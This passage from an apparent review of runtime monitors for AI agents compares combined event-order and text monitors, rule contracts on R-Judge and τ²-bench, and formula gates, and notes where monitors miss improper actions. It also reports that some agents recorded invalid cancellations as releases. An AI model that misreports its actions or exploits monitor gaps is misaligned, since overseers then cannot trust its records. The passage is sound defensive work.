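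Even leaving out irrelevant events can change a verdict. In another of Ferrando's tests, a repair required approval within the last six steps. If the monitor skips some routine steps, it undercounts the steps since the approval and can accept one that is too old.

In that test, he also combined two monitors because neither alone had all the information it needed. One checked the order of events, and the other read the text and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let through two of the six improper actions. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 proper ones. The actions were scripted, so the test shows that the two monitors work together but not how often a real agent would need them. The first monitor added only about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call, though a more complicated monitor would need extra time for its own computation.

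How well a monitor detects unsafe runs also depends on its rules. On the same R-Judge records, the contracts of Xiao and colleagues flagged 87 per cent of the unsafe runs, and 97 per cent of the runs they flagged were unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues had argued that rules about actions cannot classify most of these cases, because the cases depend on the meaning of text. But the contracts of Xiao and colleagues can also search messages for particular wording. Xiao and colleagues derived them from the benchmark's own list of risks, so they may do less well on risks that are not on the list.

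### Keeping the rules and doing what people want

A monitor treats a breach that no customer would notice the same as a serious one, unless somebody ranks the rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and checked them against 37 written rules. Claude 3.7 had completed 25 to 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field. When a task also had to be free of violations, its score fell to zero in all three fields. The main cause was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in at least 97 per cent of its successful runs. Leaving this rule out of the check raised its scores to 59, 26 and 19 per cent.

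A formula can also differ from the written rule it is meant to enforce. The τ-bench policy lets an agent identify a customer by email address or by name and postcode. Kamath and colleagues' example formula accepts only the email lookup. If it were the only rule in force, the gate would turn away customers properly identified by name and postcode, and the agent would still conform to the formula in every run.

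Approvals raise a similar problem. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records it. The gate can then check that the record comes before the action, but the record's accuracy depends on how the model understood the conversation. Ferrando does not accept a model's statement as evidence of approval, and has a separate part of the application validate the approval. This matters because a model's records can be wrong. Without a policy, Wei and colleagues' workplace assistants recorded many invalid cancellations as releases.
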